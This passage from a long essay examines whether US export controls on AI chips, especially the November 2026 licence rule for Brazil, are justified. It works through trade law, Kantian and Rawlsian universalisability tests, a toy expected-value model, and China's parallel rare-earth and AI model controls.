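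Cass Sunstein's objection to precautionary arguments also applies, because refusing approval has risks too. A Brazilian bank without enough computing power to detect fraud is exposed to harm, and a regulator who looks only at the dangers of approval will miss it.

The facts an applicant has to prove should also relate to the danger. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Bureau moved exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, include screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, which is a safety measure. But shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the exporter must show that the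 order won't divert foundry capacity from production for American users. These two conditions protect American buyers' supply, so precaution against misuse can't justify them without further argument.

The Bureau has promised case-by-case review for Brazil, which leaves open who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. It does expect sellers to gather much of that evidence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers should keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil* reports that Neil Shah of the consultancy Counterpoint Research thinks the regulatory burden has moved from hardware makers to cloud companies, because data-centre operators in the affected countries must now trace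 what their customers do.

### From refusing to sell to stopping other people's trade

A government that forbids its own companies to sell abroad restricts people who can vote it out of office, lobby it and challenge it in court, as the Californian designer can. The Taiwanese manufacturer and the buyer in Fortaleza cannot vote in American elections, so when the US government stops a sale between them, it restricts people to whom it is not democratically accountable.

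On Valentini's definition, this looks like coercion. Without the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to chips abroad, a willing seller would deliver to a willing buyer. The US government foreseeably removes that option. This goes beyond refusing to help, just as stopping a shop from selling your neighbour a ladder goes beyond refusing to lend him yours.

Defenders can reply that the Taiwanese chip would not exist without American technology. A supplier may lend a machine on condition that the borrower doesn't use it to serve certain customers, and a borrower who accepts this is not coerced when the supplier insists on it. Taiwan's foundries chose to build their production lines around American tools, and they can look for other tools if they dislike the terms.

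The comparison with a conditional loan fits a new factory whose owner knew the American rules before buying the machines. It fits poorly when Washington changes the terms afterwards, as it did for Brazil in November 2026, or when the companies that supplied the technology would be happy with the sale. The American contribution can also be very small. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a December 2024 version of the rule for chipmaking equipment. It covers foreign equipment containing any American-origin chips, and chips count as American if American machines made them. According to the study, that includes practically every chip in the world. A condition based on such a small contribution is more like a general power over the industry than the terms of a loan.

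The penalty for disobedience also matters. Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that foreign companies obey because disobedience could put them on the Entity List, a US blacklist, and cut them off from American suppliers and customers. This would threaten the survival of most technology companies. Such a penalty goes well beyond enforcing a bargain, as if a lender took back a misused machine and also got the borrower's bank and customers to drop him.

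Governments face pressure as well, because the Bureau may penalise those that tolerate evasion. The possible penalties include controls on other kinds of chips, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). This threat gives Brazil a reason to police its own companies on Washington's behalf, which goes further than asking it not to misuse American goods. Singapore's government has said that it won't tolerate businesses using their presence there to evade foreign export restrictions. It may well be sincere, but a statement made under such pressure is weak evidence that it agreed freely.

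China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion, as IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports. China is not a disinterested critic, and the CSIS study notes that China's own export law now allows controls on particular countries and on trade outside its borders. The charge is still basically right when the seller is Taiwanese and the buyer Brazilian. That doesn't settle whether the rule is wrong, because coercion can be justified, as it is when police stop a lorry full of explosives. But the US government owes the seller and the buyer a justification, and it needs to say more than that it doesn't have to sell.

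Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, takes roughly this position from the Brazilian side. She accepts that no country is obliged to hand strategic technology to its adversaries and calls the security argument serious, but objects that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. An American defender could accept both points and still think the rule worthwhile, but would then have to show why Brazil should accept that dependence.

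### How trade law allots the burden

Trade law starts from a presumption against export restrictions. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from restricting exports to one another through bans, quotas or licences, with some exceptions. A complaining state must show that a restriction exists, and the restricting state must then show that an exception covers it. In effect, the treaty puts the burden of justification on the restricting state, as Valentini would, though it does so to protect commerce rather than freedom.

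Even this first step is difficult in the Fortaleza case, because Article XI fits most easily where a government restricts exports from its own territory, and these servers would leave from Taiwan. Brazil would have to persuade a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, that Article XI covers an American restriction on a Taiwanese export.

If Brazil succeeded, the United States would invoke Article XXI, the security exception. Under this article, nothing in the treaty prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods traded to supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (as reprinted in Jean Monnet Program, 2025).

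The dispute is over the words "it considers". The United States reads them as making the exception self-judging, so that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. In a letter to Taiwan's representative, Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". A serious argument for this reading is that states signed a trade agreement, and few of them are likely to have meant to let a panel of three trade experts in Geneva decide what their survival requires. The panel may also be unable to see the intelligence behind a measure.

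A WTO panel rejected the American reading in April 2019, in the first ruling on the Article XXI exception. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen 2021, *Separating the political from the economic*). Ukraine complained, and Russia invoked the exception. The panel held that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2019), with part of the question for the panel to decide and part for the state.

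The panel itself decides whether one of the three headings applies. For an emergency in international relations, it looked for something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. The state then decides what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but it must act in good faith. The measure must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests (quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019). The panel also expected a state to describe its interests more precisely the further the situation was from armed conflict.

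Russia passed the test because its relations with Ukraine were plainly an emergency and the panel found the transit restrictions plausible enough. A state has to prove that there is an emergency, but it doesn't have to prove that its measure works, that a milder one would fail, or that the harm to others is proportionate. A fair justification would normally require all three. A government could therefore win under Article XXI without having justified its rule to Brazil.

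The dispute resembles the Fortaleza case in that Russia was also obstructing trade between two other countries. But the Ukrainian goods had to cross Russian territory. Servers shipped from Taiwan to Brazil don't have to pass through the United States, so American control over the sale depends only on technology.

It is uncertain how the November rule would fare. There is nothing close to an emergency between the United States and Brazil, so Washington would probably point to its relations with China, or argue that chips rented to Chinese companies indirectly supply the Chinese military. The second argument is easier to make about a particular customer than about a whole country. In December 2022, WTO panels in several cases rejected American security defences of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required kind, but the United States did not accept the rulings.

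The United States has at least applied its reading of Article XXI to a dispute between other countries. When South Korea complained about Japanese restrictions on materials for making chips, the American delegation said that measures based on national security were "not appropriate for adjudication in the WTO", according to a meeting report on antidumping.vn. Both countries were American allies, so the United States had no obvious favourite. Still, letting every government judge its own case gives more freedom to governments that have chips to withhold than to those that don't.

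### China's complaint and the missing appeal court

China challenged the first American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, in case DS615. The US trade representative's record of the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the ban on export restrictions among the provisions China invoked, along with rules on equal treatment of trading partners, publication of trade regulations, investment, patents and services.

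When China filed a WTO complaint against US chip controls, Third World Network explained that disputes begin with consultations and that the complainant can request a panel if these fail. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations. The United States accepted Taiwan but refused Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In January 2026, more than three years after China filed, the US trade representative's office still listed the complaint as pending, with no panel. No WTO judge had ruled on whether the controls are lawful.

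China may have had little to gain from going further. A state that loses a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, and a ruling under appeal doesn't become binding. The Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals because the United States has for years refused to fill vacancies. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to begin filling the seats, and the United States again declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Some members have set up a substitute arbitration system, but it binds only those that join, and the United States hasn't. China also restricts exports, such as rare earths, so it might not welcome a strict ruling on the security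 exception.

At the same meeting Brazil made its first request for a panel on American tariffs, and the United States objected. WTO rules let a defending state block the first request but not the second, so Brazil can probably get its panel by asking again. It could challenge the chip rule the same way. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the Brazilian government has not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, though officials were not especially worried.

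### What an adequate justification would include

A controlling state could do much to justify its rules even without a court. It could begin by publishing criteria precise enough for a country to know how to get off the list. One of the Bureau's main criteria for Brazil, the strength of its export controls, is fairly definite, since a country can strengthen them by passing a law and hiring inspectors. The other main criterion, cooperation with the United States, could cover almost anything, including matters unrelated to chips.

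Evidence should then show that the country meets the criteria. Washington gave two reasons for listing Brazil, according to Exame: the rapid growth of its data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business. It didn't accuse Brazil of deliberately passing chips to China. These facts may be grounds for watching a country, but neither is a case of diversion. Diario de Pernambuco reports that the risk was officially described as above normal, while A&O Shearman also describes it as "unacceptable". A risk can be above normal and still be small, so showing that it is above normal doesn't establish that it is unacceptable.

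Thin evidence also leaves room for other explanations. Igor Lucena, an economist at the Brazilian research institute FGV IBRE, told the Brazilian press that he sees the rule as a response to Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and to President Lula's criticism of Washington. He may be wrong, and Tribuna do Paraná gives no evidence from inside the US government for his view. But outsiders can't easily dismiss it while the official case rests on the number of data centres. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra complains more broadly that American chip policy mixes national security with industrial policy. The exemption for American-owned companies raises the same suspicion, though it also has a security rationale, since Washington can supervise those companies more easily.

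An expiry date would change who has to act. Without one, a country that has improved its controls must persuade the Bureau to remove it from the list, and it stays listed if officials do nothing. If the listing lapsed after, say, two years, the Bureau would have to make its case again with new evidence. The November rule is an "interim final rule", but "interim" means only that the Bureau may revise it after public comment, not that it will end. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months after the US government announced that it wouldn't enforce it.

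Those affected should also get a hearing. Foreign companies and governments may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. That is a real opportunity, but the Bureau that wrote the rule will also decide what to do with the comments.

Independent review is the weakest part of the American system. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review. A company refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, but a country can't use that procedure to contest its place on a list.

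Congress can review the policy, and its members have pressed for stricter controls. Kumar recounts that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban the export of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and require congressional approval of individual licences. This is proper democratic oversight of the executive on behalf of Americans, but members of Congress have few reasons to ask whether a Brazilian buyer got a fair decision, because the buyer can't vote in American elections.

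### Principled criteria would also sort states

Kumar argues that a country in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule has no international forum in which to contest its classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Writing in June 2026, he treats the rule's three groups as the current system, although the United States never enforced them. His complaint applies better to the rule that followed in November. Brazil did get a brief explanation that month, and it can complain to the WTO, but no body can examine the explanation and make a decision that the United States accepts as binding.

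He bases his argument partly on sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that all states are equal in law. It has never meant equal wealth or power, so Iceland is China's legal equal but has no claim to an equal army. A state that refuses to export chips therefore doesn't obviously violate the principle. A state that controls sales between Taiwan and Brazil comes closer, because it makes rules for other countries' trade, which it would resent them doing to it, and so claims a kind of authority over them that legal equals don't have.

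Kumar also appeals to the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986, with only the United States voting against. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and it gives states the main responsibility for their own people's development, alongside a duty to cooperate. Kumar warns that if one state rations the computing power modern economies depend on, an executive order could effectively cancel the right. That overstates the restrictions on Brazil, where companies can still apply for licences and rent computing power from American-owned data centres. It would be closer to the truth for a country that could neither buy nor rent computing power.

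Kumar's remedy is publicly stated and principled criteria, a role for affected states in setting them, and some procedure for review. He then raises the best objection to his own proposal, which is that principled criteria would also sort states, and technologically advanced states would have the most influence over what counts as principled. For example, a treaty that gave chips to countries with good export controls would still favour those that could afford inspectors. Kumar concludes that this complicates the case for reform without defeating it. He seems right, because excluded states can fairly object to being sorted without reasons or any say, but not to sorting itself, since any rule that distinguishes safe buyers from dangerous ones has to sort.

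His historical example is the end of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the communist countries during the Cold War. The states it targeted had no part in it. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. More states joined, including Russia, and they published their control lists and met regularly to review them. The CSIS study quotes the founding document's promise that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

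The example supports Kumar only partly. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the five countries added in November 2026, all remain outside Wassenaar, so they would have had no say there. The arrangement also works by consensus, and Kumar notes that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States, the strongest member, responded by acting alone and by making arrangements with selected allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. Wider participation gave more states a say, but it also gave one of them a veto. A future arrangement would need some way of including states like Brazil without letting any single member block every decision.

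Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The vote was 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly adopted another resolution in 2022, and the United States and most of its allies again voted against it. These votes show that many governments resent export controls, including some that have no dispute with the United States. They are weaker evidence about whether the controls are fair, because fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the 2021 text, China runs extensive export controls itself, and a general statement about peaceful uses can't establish whether the Fortaleza order is safe.

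### The reply from secrecy and speed

Officials have two practical objections to justifying export controls in public before imposing them. The evidence for a control often comes from spies or informers, and publishing it could endanger them and show smugglers which routes to avoid. Advance notice also defeats the purpose, because if the Bureau held a year of hearings before restricting a chip, buyers would spend the year stockpiling it.

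The CSIS study gives reason to take the objection about speed seriously. It attributes one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to Nvidia A100 chips that DeepSeek reportedly stockpiled before the October 2022 controls. Nvidia then had a year to sell China slightly weaker chips, which the Bureau later judged nearly as good for training AI. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years even when nobody obstructs it, and by then a chip may be two generations old.

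But speed matters most in the first weeks. The Bureau can impose a control at once and still give its reasons soon afterwards, hear objections within months and let the control lapse if it can't make its case. The need for surprise is a poor reason for denying Brazil a hearing a year after the rule took effect, since by then anyone who wanted to stockpile has done so or missed the chance.

Courts and diplomats have dealt with secret evidence before. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled European sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed as a supporter of terrorism, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The following year the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list. Governments may refuse to share confidential information with the ombudsperson, which is a weakness of the system, but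 when they agree, an independent person can check a secret case without publishing it.

A similar reviewer for chip controls could read the intelligence on Brazil and report only whether it supports the listing. The United States would have to trust the reviewer with its secrets, and Brazil would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence. A former official from a third country that both governments respect might be suitable. The United States has less to fear from a review if its evidence is good, and it could begin by allowing reviews for countries it doesn't accuse of anything.

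## Would the rule be acceptable if another state held the lead?

The United States could publish its criteria, hear Brazil's objections and accept independent review, yet still apply a rule it would never accept from another state. To test this, suppose the best AI chips depended on Chinese technology, and a Taiwanese company needed a licence from Beijing before it could sell servers to a data centre in Texas. Americans who would find that outrageous need to explain why their own licence requirement is different. Philosophers call this requirement for consistency universalisability, meaning that a rule must be acceptable when applied to everyone in the same position, including oneself.

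### Four forms of the test

The simplest version of this test is to swap the states' names and check whether the rule-maker would still accept the rule. This is good at exposing double standards, but as Immanuel Kant noticed, disliking a rule from the other side doesn't show that it is unfair. A convicted thief can truthfully tell the judge that the judge wouldn't want to go to prison either, even if the sentence is just.

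In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant applies his own version of the test to a person's maxim, meaning the principle behind an action, including its purpose. He asks whether the person could will that everyone act on it, and he thinks a maxim can fail in two ways. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay involves a contradiction in conception, because if everyone did this, no lender would believe such promises and the trick would be impossible. Resolving never to help others involves a contradiction in the will. A world without help is possible, but the person can't rationally want to live in it, because they will sometimes need help themselves.

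Suppose a government's maxim is to keep its technological lead by withholding whatever its rivals depend on. No country makes frontier chips alone, so if every government did this, the leader would lose the foreign machines and minerals behind its lead. Some philosophers count this kind of self-defeat as Kant's first contradiction, the contradiction in conception. Others hold that a maxim is contradictory in this sense only if a world where everyone follows it is impossible, and they would say this world is only poorer. The maxim still leads to Kant's second contradiction, the contradiction in the will, because a government that needs foreign minerals for its own weapons can't rationally want all suppliers to cut off their rivals.

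T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one somebody could reasonably reject. He compares people's complaints one at a time, so a large number of small complaints can't outweigh a grave one. A biologist who is denied a model that could design a dangerous virus has a complaint, but someone whom the virus might kill has a much stronger one, so the biologist can't reasonably reject the restriction. If the restriction is instead meant to protect American jobs, a Brazilian engineer who loses her job because of it has as strong a complaint as the American engineer who would otherwise have lost his.

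Rawls's representatives of peoples choose behind a "veil of ignorance", and it is natural to add which state leads in AI to the things they don't know. Even a selfish representative would then have to consider how a rule treats states without the technology. Rawls included only peoples with liberal or otherwise "decent" institutions in this agreement, so extending it to every state goes beyond what he proposed.

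### How the wording changes the result

All four forms need a description of the rule, and several descriptions fit the same licence refusal. The first is that the United States may exclude China. Because this principle names two countries, it gives no guidance to anyone else, and nobody can universalise it as it stands. Its defender has to say what about the two countries justifies the exclusion. Swapping the names gives the principle that China may exclude the United States, which no American government would accept.

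A defender might say instead that a leading state may exclude a rival. This principle is general, but it would also let China withhold batteries or minerals now, and AI models if it took the lead. It has the same problems that Kant would find in the maxim of keeping a lead, and people in the excluded state could reject it on Scanlon's terms or under Forst's right to justification. A representative behind the veil might favour it, reasoning that close rivals cut corners on safety and that one clear leader is therefore better for everyone. That is a serious argument, but it depends on the leader using its advantage to be careful, which the principle doesn't require.

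The most defensible version of the rule lets any holder of a dangerous capability exclude those who can't secure it or have shown hostile intent. Americans would presumably accept this from a French laboratory that refused to send them smallpox samples because an American laboratory had leaked. The rule would also apply to the state that proposed it, so if a Chinese company built the best model for breaking into computer networks, Beijing could invoke the rule against Washington. Chinese officials already fear that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software weaknesses and attack Chinese interests, according to two sources cited in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

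Only part of American policy fits this wording. Refusing chips to North Korea clearly fits. The licence requirement for Brazil fits if Brazil can't keep chips away from unauthorised users, which published evidence hasn't yet established. The cap on some chip shipments to China, which depends on the size of American orders, doesn't fit.

### A choice made before anyone knows who will lead

In this invented example, ten states of equal size know that one of them will soon develop a powerful AI technology. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being the leader, and they must agree on a rule before they find out which it will be.

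Under open access, the leader sells to everyone and each state gains 10 units. Under exclusion, the leader gains 13, while the other nine gain 3 each from services that the leader sells them. Under conditional access, the leader sells only to states that pass an inspection. Suppose seven of the nine pass. The leader gains 11, the seven gain 9 each after paying for the inspections, and the two that fail gain 3 each. The average gains are:

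Open access: 10

Conditional access: (11 + 7 × 9 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10 = 8

Exclusion: (13 + 9 × 3) ÷ 10 = 4

Someone in a state that receives the technology might also misuse it, and one serious misuse would cost every state 40 units. Let p be the probability of this under open access. Suppose inspections remove three-quarters of the risk and exclusion removes all of it. The expected gains are then:

Open access: 10 − 40p

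Conditional access: 8 − 40 × (p ÷ 4) = 8 − 10p

Exclusion: 4

A risk-neutral state, which cares only about the expected gain, prefers open access when p is below about 6.7 per cent, conditional access from there to 40 per cent, and exclusion above that. A cautious state that gives the damage double weight switches at lower values of p, about 3.3 per cent and 20 per cent.

| Probability of misuse (p) | Open access | Conditional access | Exclusion | Risk-neutral choice | Cautious choice |
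|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 7.8 | 4 | Open | Open |
| 5% | 8 | 7.5 | 4 | Open | Conditional |
| 15% | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | Conditional | Conditional |
| 30% | −2 | 5 | 4 | Conditional | Exclusion |
| 50% | −10 | 3 | 4 | Exclusion | Exclusion |

Rawls recommended a much stricter caution for justice within a single society, which is to choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −30 under open access, 3 under exclusion, and −37 under conditional access, where a state might fail the inspection and still suffer the misuse. States that reasoned this way would choose exclusion even if misuse were extremely unlikely. The economist John Harsanyi thought this reasoning absurd, because anyone who followed it would turn down a good job in another city to avoid a tiny risk of dying on the flight there.

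The case for exclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that the leader itself never misuses the technology. Let q be the probability that a leader with a monopoly uses the technology against the others, so that each of them loses 40. Suppose this can't happen under the other two rules, because several states have the technology and deter one another. The expected gain from exclusion falls to 4 − 36q. Even where p is 50 per cent, exclusion beats conditional access by only one unit, so a risk-neutral state would switch to conditional access once q exceeded 1 in 36, or about 2.8 per cent. The strictly cautious states would switch to open access, because the worst outcome under exclusion is now −37.

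The choice also depends heavily on the inspections. If they removed only half the risk of misuse, the risk-neutral state would abandon conditional access for exclusion at 20 per cent instead of 40. If they removed none, conditional access would always be worse than open access. A government that wants to defend exclusion from behind the veil of ignorance therefore has to show that misuse is likely, that inspections would do little about it, and that the leader can be trusted with a monopoly. American policy papers often discuss the first two, but Americans tend to take the third for granted, as the Chinese probably would if China led.

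### When China used the same powers

The roles are already partly reversed in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking, because China dominates the supply. On 9 October 2025, its Ministry of Commerce announced a licence requirement that extended to goods made outside China. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a German manufacturer selling Poland a motor part with a magnet containing Chinese dysprosium would have needed a licence from Beijing if the dysprosium made up at least 0.1 per cent of the part's value. Certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese rare-earth technology would also have needed a licence.

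The ministry would in principle have refused foreign military users. It would have decided case by case on materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Jones Day (2025) described the measures as China's first controls on foreign-made goods and its version of the American foreign direct product rule.

American officials reacted to the measures much as a Brazilian might have reacted to the chip rule. DTN (2025) quoted Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, calling them "an exercise of economic coercion on every country of the world", and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, saying "this is China versus the world". The chairman of the House Select Committee on China called them "an economic declaration of war" in a statement in the committee's *ICYMI* (2025). President Trump threatened tariffs of 100 per cent, according to Axios' *Bessent says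 China "can't be trusted" as trade fight escalates* (2025).

MOFCOM (2025) answered the tariff threat on 13 October by accusing the United States of a "double standard". Its best evidence was that the lowest American threshold for controlling foreign-made goods is zero, as in the December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment. Two days later Greer nevertheless complained that China could control a product containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. MOFCOM also compared the more than 3,000 items on the American control list with about 900 on its own. This is weaker evidence, because one broad item can cover more trade than fifty narrow ones. Its assurance that Chinese export controls "are not export bans" was misleading, because China was then banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

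China's foreign ministry condemned the American chip rule of November 2026 as "economic coercion", Greer's phrase, and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Both governments had thus claimed authority over trade between third countries, and each had condemned the other for doing so.

Both governments could become consistent either by giving up control over foreign-made goods or by accepting it from each other, so their inconsistency doesn't show which half of each position is wrong. A defender of the American rules can also argue that the Chinese ones are broader. The law firm Mayer Brown found the terms similar but noted that the Chinese rules covered a wide range of commercial goods without reference to their security uses (*PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials*, Mondaq, 2025).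 They would also have required permits for exports to every country, whereas most of Europe can buy advanced AI chips without an American licence. On this argument, the United States could accept narrow Chinese controls on a dangerous technology and still object to these.

That position is coherent, but it supports only part of what Washington claims. It justifies controls only as far as the danger extends, so the presence of American technology in a product isn't enough to justify them. Greer's complaint about coercion of other countries also remains partly valid. If Beijing wrongs the German manufacturer by regulating its sale to Poland, Washington needs a strong security reason before it may regulate a Taiwanese manufacturer's sale to Brazil.

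The Chinese rules on foreign-made goods have not taken effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and the next month China suspended the October measures for a year. The United States reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its controls to foreign subsidiaries half-owned by blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension in November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert's *China* now lists the rules as due to apply from 11 January.

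A separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports runs until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that exporters still need ordinary licences and still may not supply the American military. The controls are therefore paused, and Beijing can restore them by letting the suspension expire.

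### If China withheld its best models

Chinese companies have gained users around the world by publishing the parameters of their best models, so the American and Chinese positions on models used to look very different. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (Business Times, 2026) cited another report that officials had asked companies about restricting foreign downloads of model parameters.

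A draft the ministry published on 16 October would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its parameters and source code, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Washington chose the same 10²⁶ figure for its AI Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that figure by 20 October; the largest had used about a fifth as much computing power. Four Chinese models exceeded two trillion parameters.

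Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that under China's draft controls, foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services without a licence. Installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and officials have promised automatic approval for some open-source work. Companies must already register some transfers of the listed technologies, but the licence requirements were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

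China's official reasons for its draft AI export controls resemble those Washington gives for its own. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It also maintained that the draft targets no particular country, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported. If Beijing believes these reasons, it accepts that a state may withhold AI on security grounds. It can still argue that American officials apply this principle badly, but it can no longer easily dismiss the principle as a mere pretext.

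The draft would also put American companies in the same position as the Brazilian data centre. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai already offers models through Amazon Web Services. If a future Z.ai model met one of the three conditions, an American cloud company that wanted to host it might have to wait for a licence from Beijing. A Chinese company that ran the model in its own data centre abroad could qualify for automatic approval. That approval closely resembles the American exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and Brazil, so Americans who defend the exemption would have little ground to object to the Chinese rule.

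Other countries would lose more. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Countries without easy access to American chips or closed models have so far been able to use Chinese open-weight models instead. If China and the United States both withheld their best work from outsiders, each could accept the other's rule in exchange for keeping its own, but India would be excluded by both. We would overlook this harm if we only swapped the two leaders, but not if we used Rawls's version of the test, because his representatives must also consider that they might represent India.

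### Rules worded to pass

A rule can favour one country without naming it. For example, "Any state that designed the first commercial microprocessor may license advanced chips" is worded generally but applies only to the United States. The test is useful only if it excludes such wording.

Kant would reply that the test applies to the principle someone really acts on, whatever wording they publish. Outsiders can't observe a government's motives directly, but they can look for cases where its stated reason and its interest lead to different decisions. Suppose Brazil adopted excellent export controls but continued to annoy Washington about other matters. If the Bureau of Industry and Security then removed the licence requirement, its stated concern about diversion would look sincere.

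The text of a rule also gives some evidence of what it is for. China's draft would ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code, which fits its stated purpose. The top-ten condition fits that purpose badly. The rankings include how often people use a model, which doesn't make it dangerous, and a model ranked eleventh could still be dangerous. A rule tied to rank is more likely to protect a lead than to prevent attacks. ChinaTalk reads several of the proposed controls as mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

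An opinion column in Business Standard from July 2026 suggests that genuine security concerns might explain limits on exporting cheap Chinese models, because those models had extended Beijing's economic power and the limits would sacrifice some of it. A restriction that hurts the state imposing it is better evidence of sincerity than one that profits it. Still, governments can also accept losses now because they expect a larger advantage later.

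### Keeping an advantage

Universalisability need not forbid every advantage. A state that wants to lead apparently wants something it can't will for everyone, since not everyone can lead, but a runner who trains to win is in the same position. Nobody thinks that training is unfair, because every runner can try to win and accept that the others are trying too. Tripping another runner is unfair because no runner can accept a race in which everyone does it.

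By this standard a state may pay for research, attract foreign scientists and build more power stations than its rivals. States behind the veil might even agree to some exclusive rights. Patents exclude competitors, but they are open to inventors from every country, they encourage invention and they expire. A temporary advantage under a similar general rule could well meet the standard.

An export ban is harder to classify. A company that keeps its best chips for its own data centres is like a runner who trains in private, because it uses what it has and leaves everyone else free to do the same. A government that stops a Taiwanese company from supplying a Brazilian one is interfering with two other competitors. Preserving a lead doesn't justify that interference, though preventing a grave harm might.

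### Leaders who trust themselves

American officials may accept the argument so far but reply that the roles aren't really reversible, because the United States would use its lead responsibly and China would not. MOFCOM also calls China "a responsible major country" while defending its own controls. Every leading state claims to be responsible, so the claim alone can't show which ones are trustworthy. The next section considers whether a state's form of government can support such a claim.

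Some leaders may still be more trustworthy than others. A surgeon and a quack may both be sincerely confident, but patients would be wise to choose the surgeon because other people can check her examinations and past operations. A leader that wants others to accept its monopoly needs similar evidence, preferably gathered by someone independent of that leader. In the invented example, a 3 per cent chance of abuse was enough to change a risk-neutral state's choice, even with a 50 per cent chance of misuse by others. A government's word can hardly establish that the risk from its successors over the next twenty years will be below 3 per cent.

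### States that refuse the test

Realists about international politics reject this test. Kenneth Waltz argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they must protect themselves. If that only describes how states behave, it leaves open how they ought to behave. Hans Morgenthau made the stronger claim that a statesman has no right to sacrifice the nation's survival to a moral principle, because the lives at stake aren't his own. On this view, a president who sold a rival a decisive weapon because a moral principle required it would betray the people who elected him.

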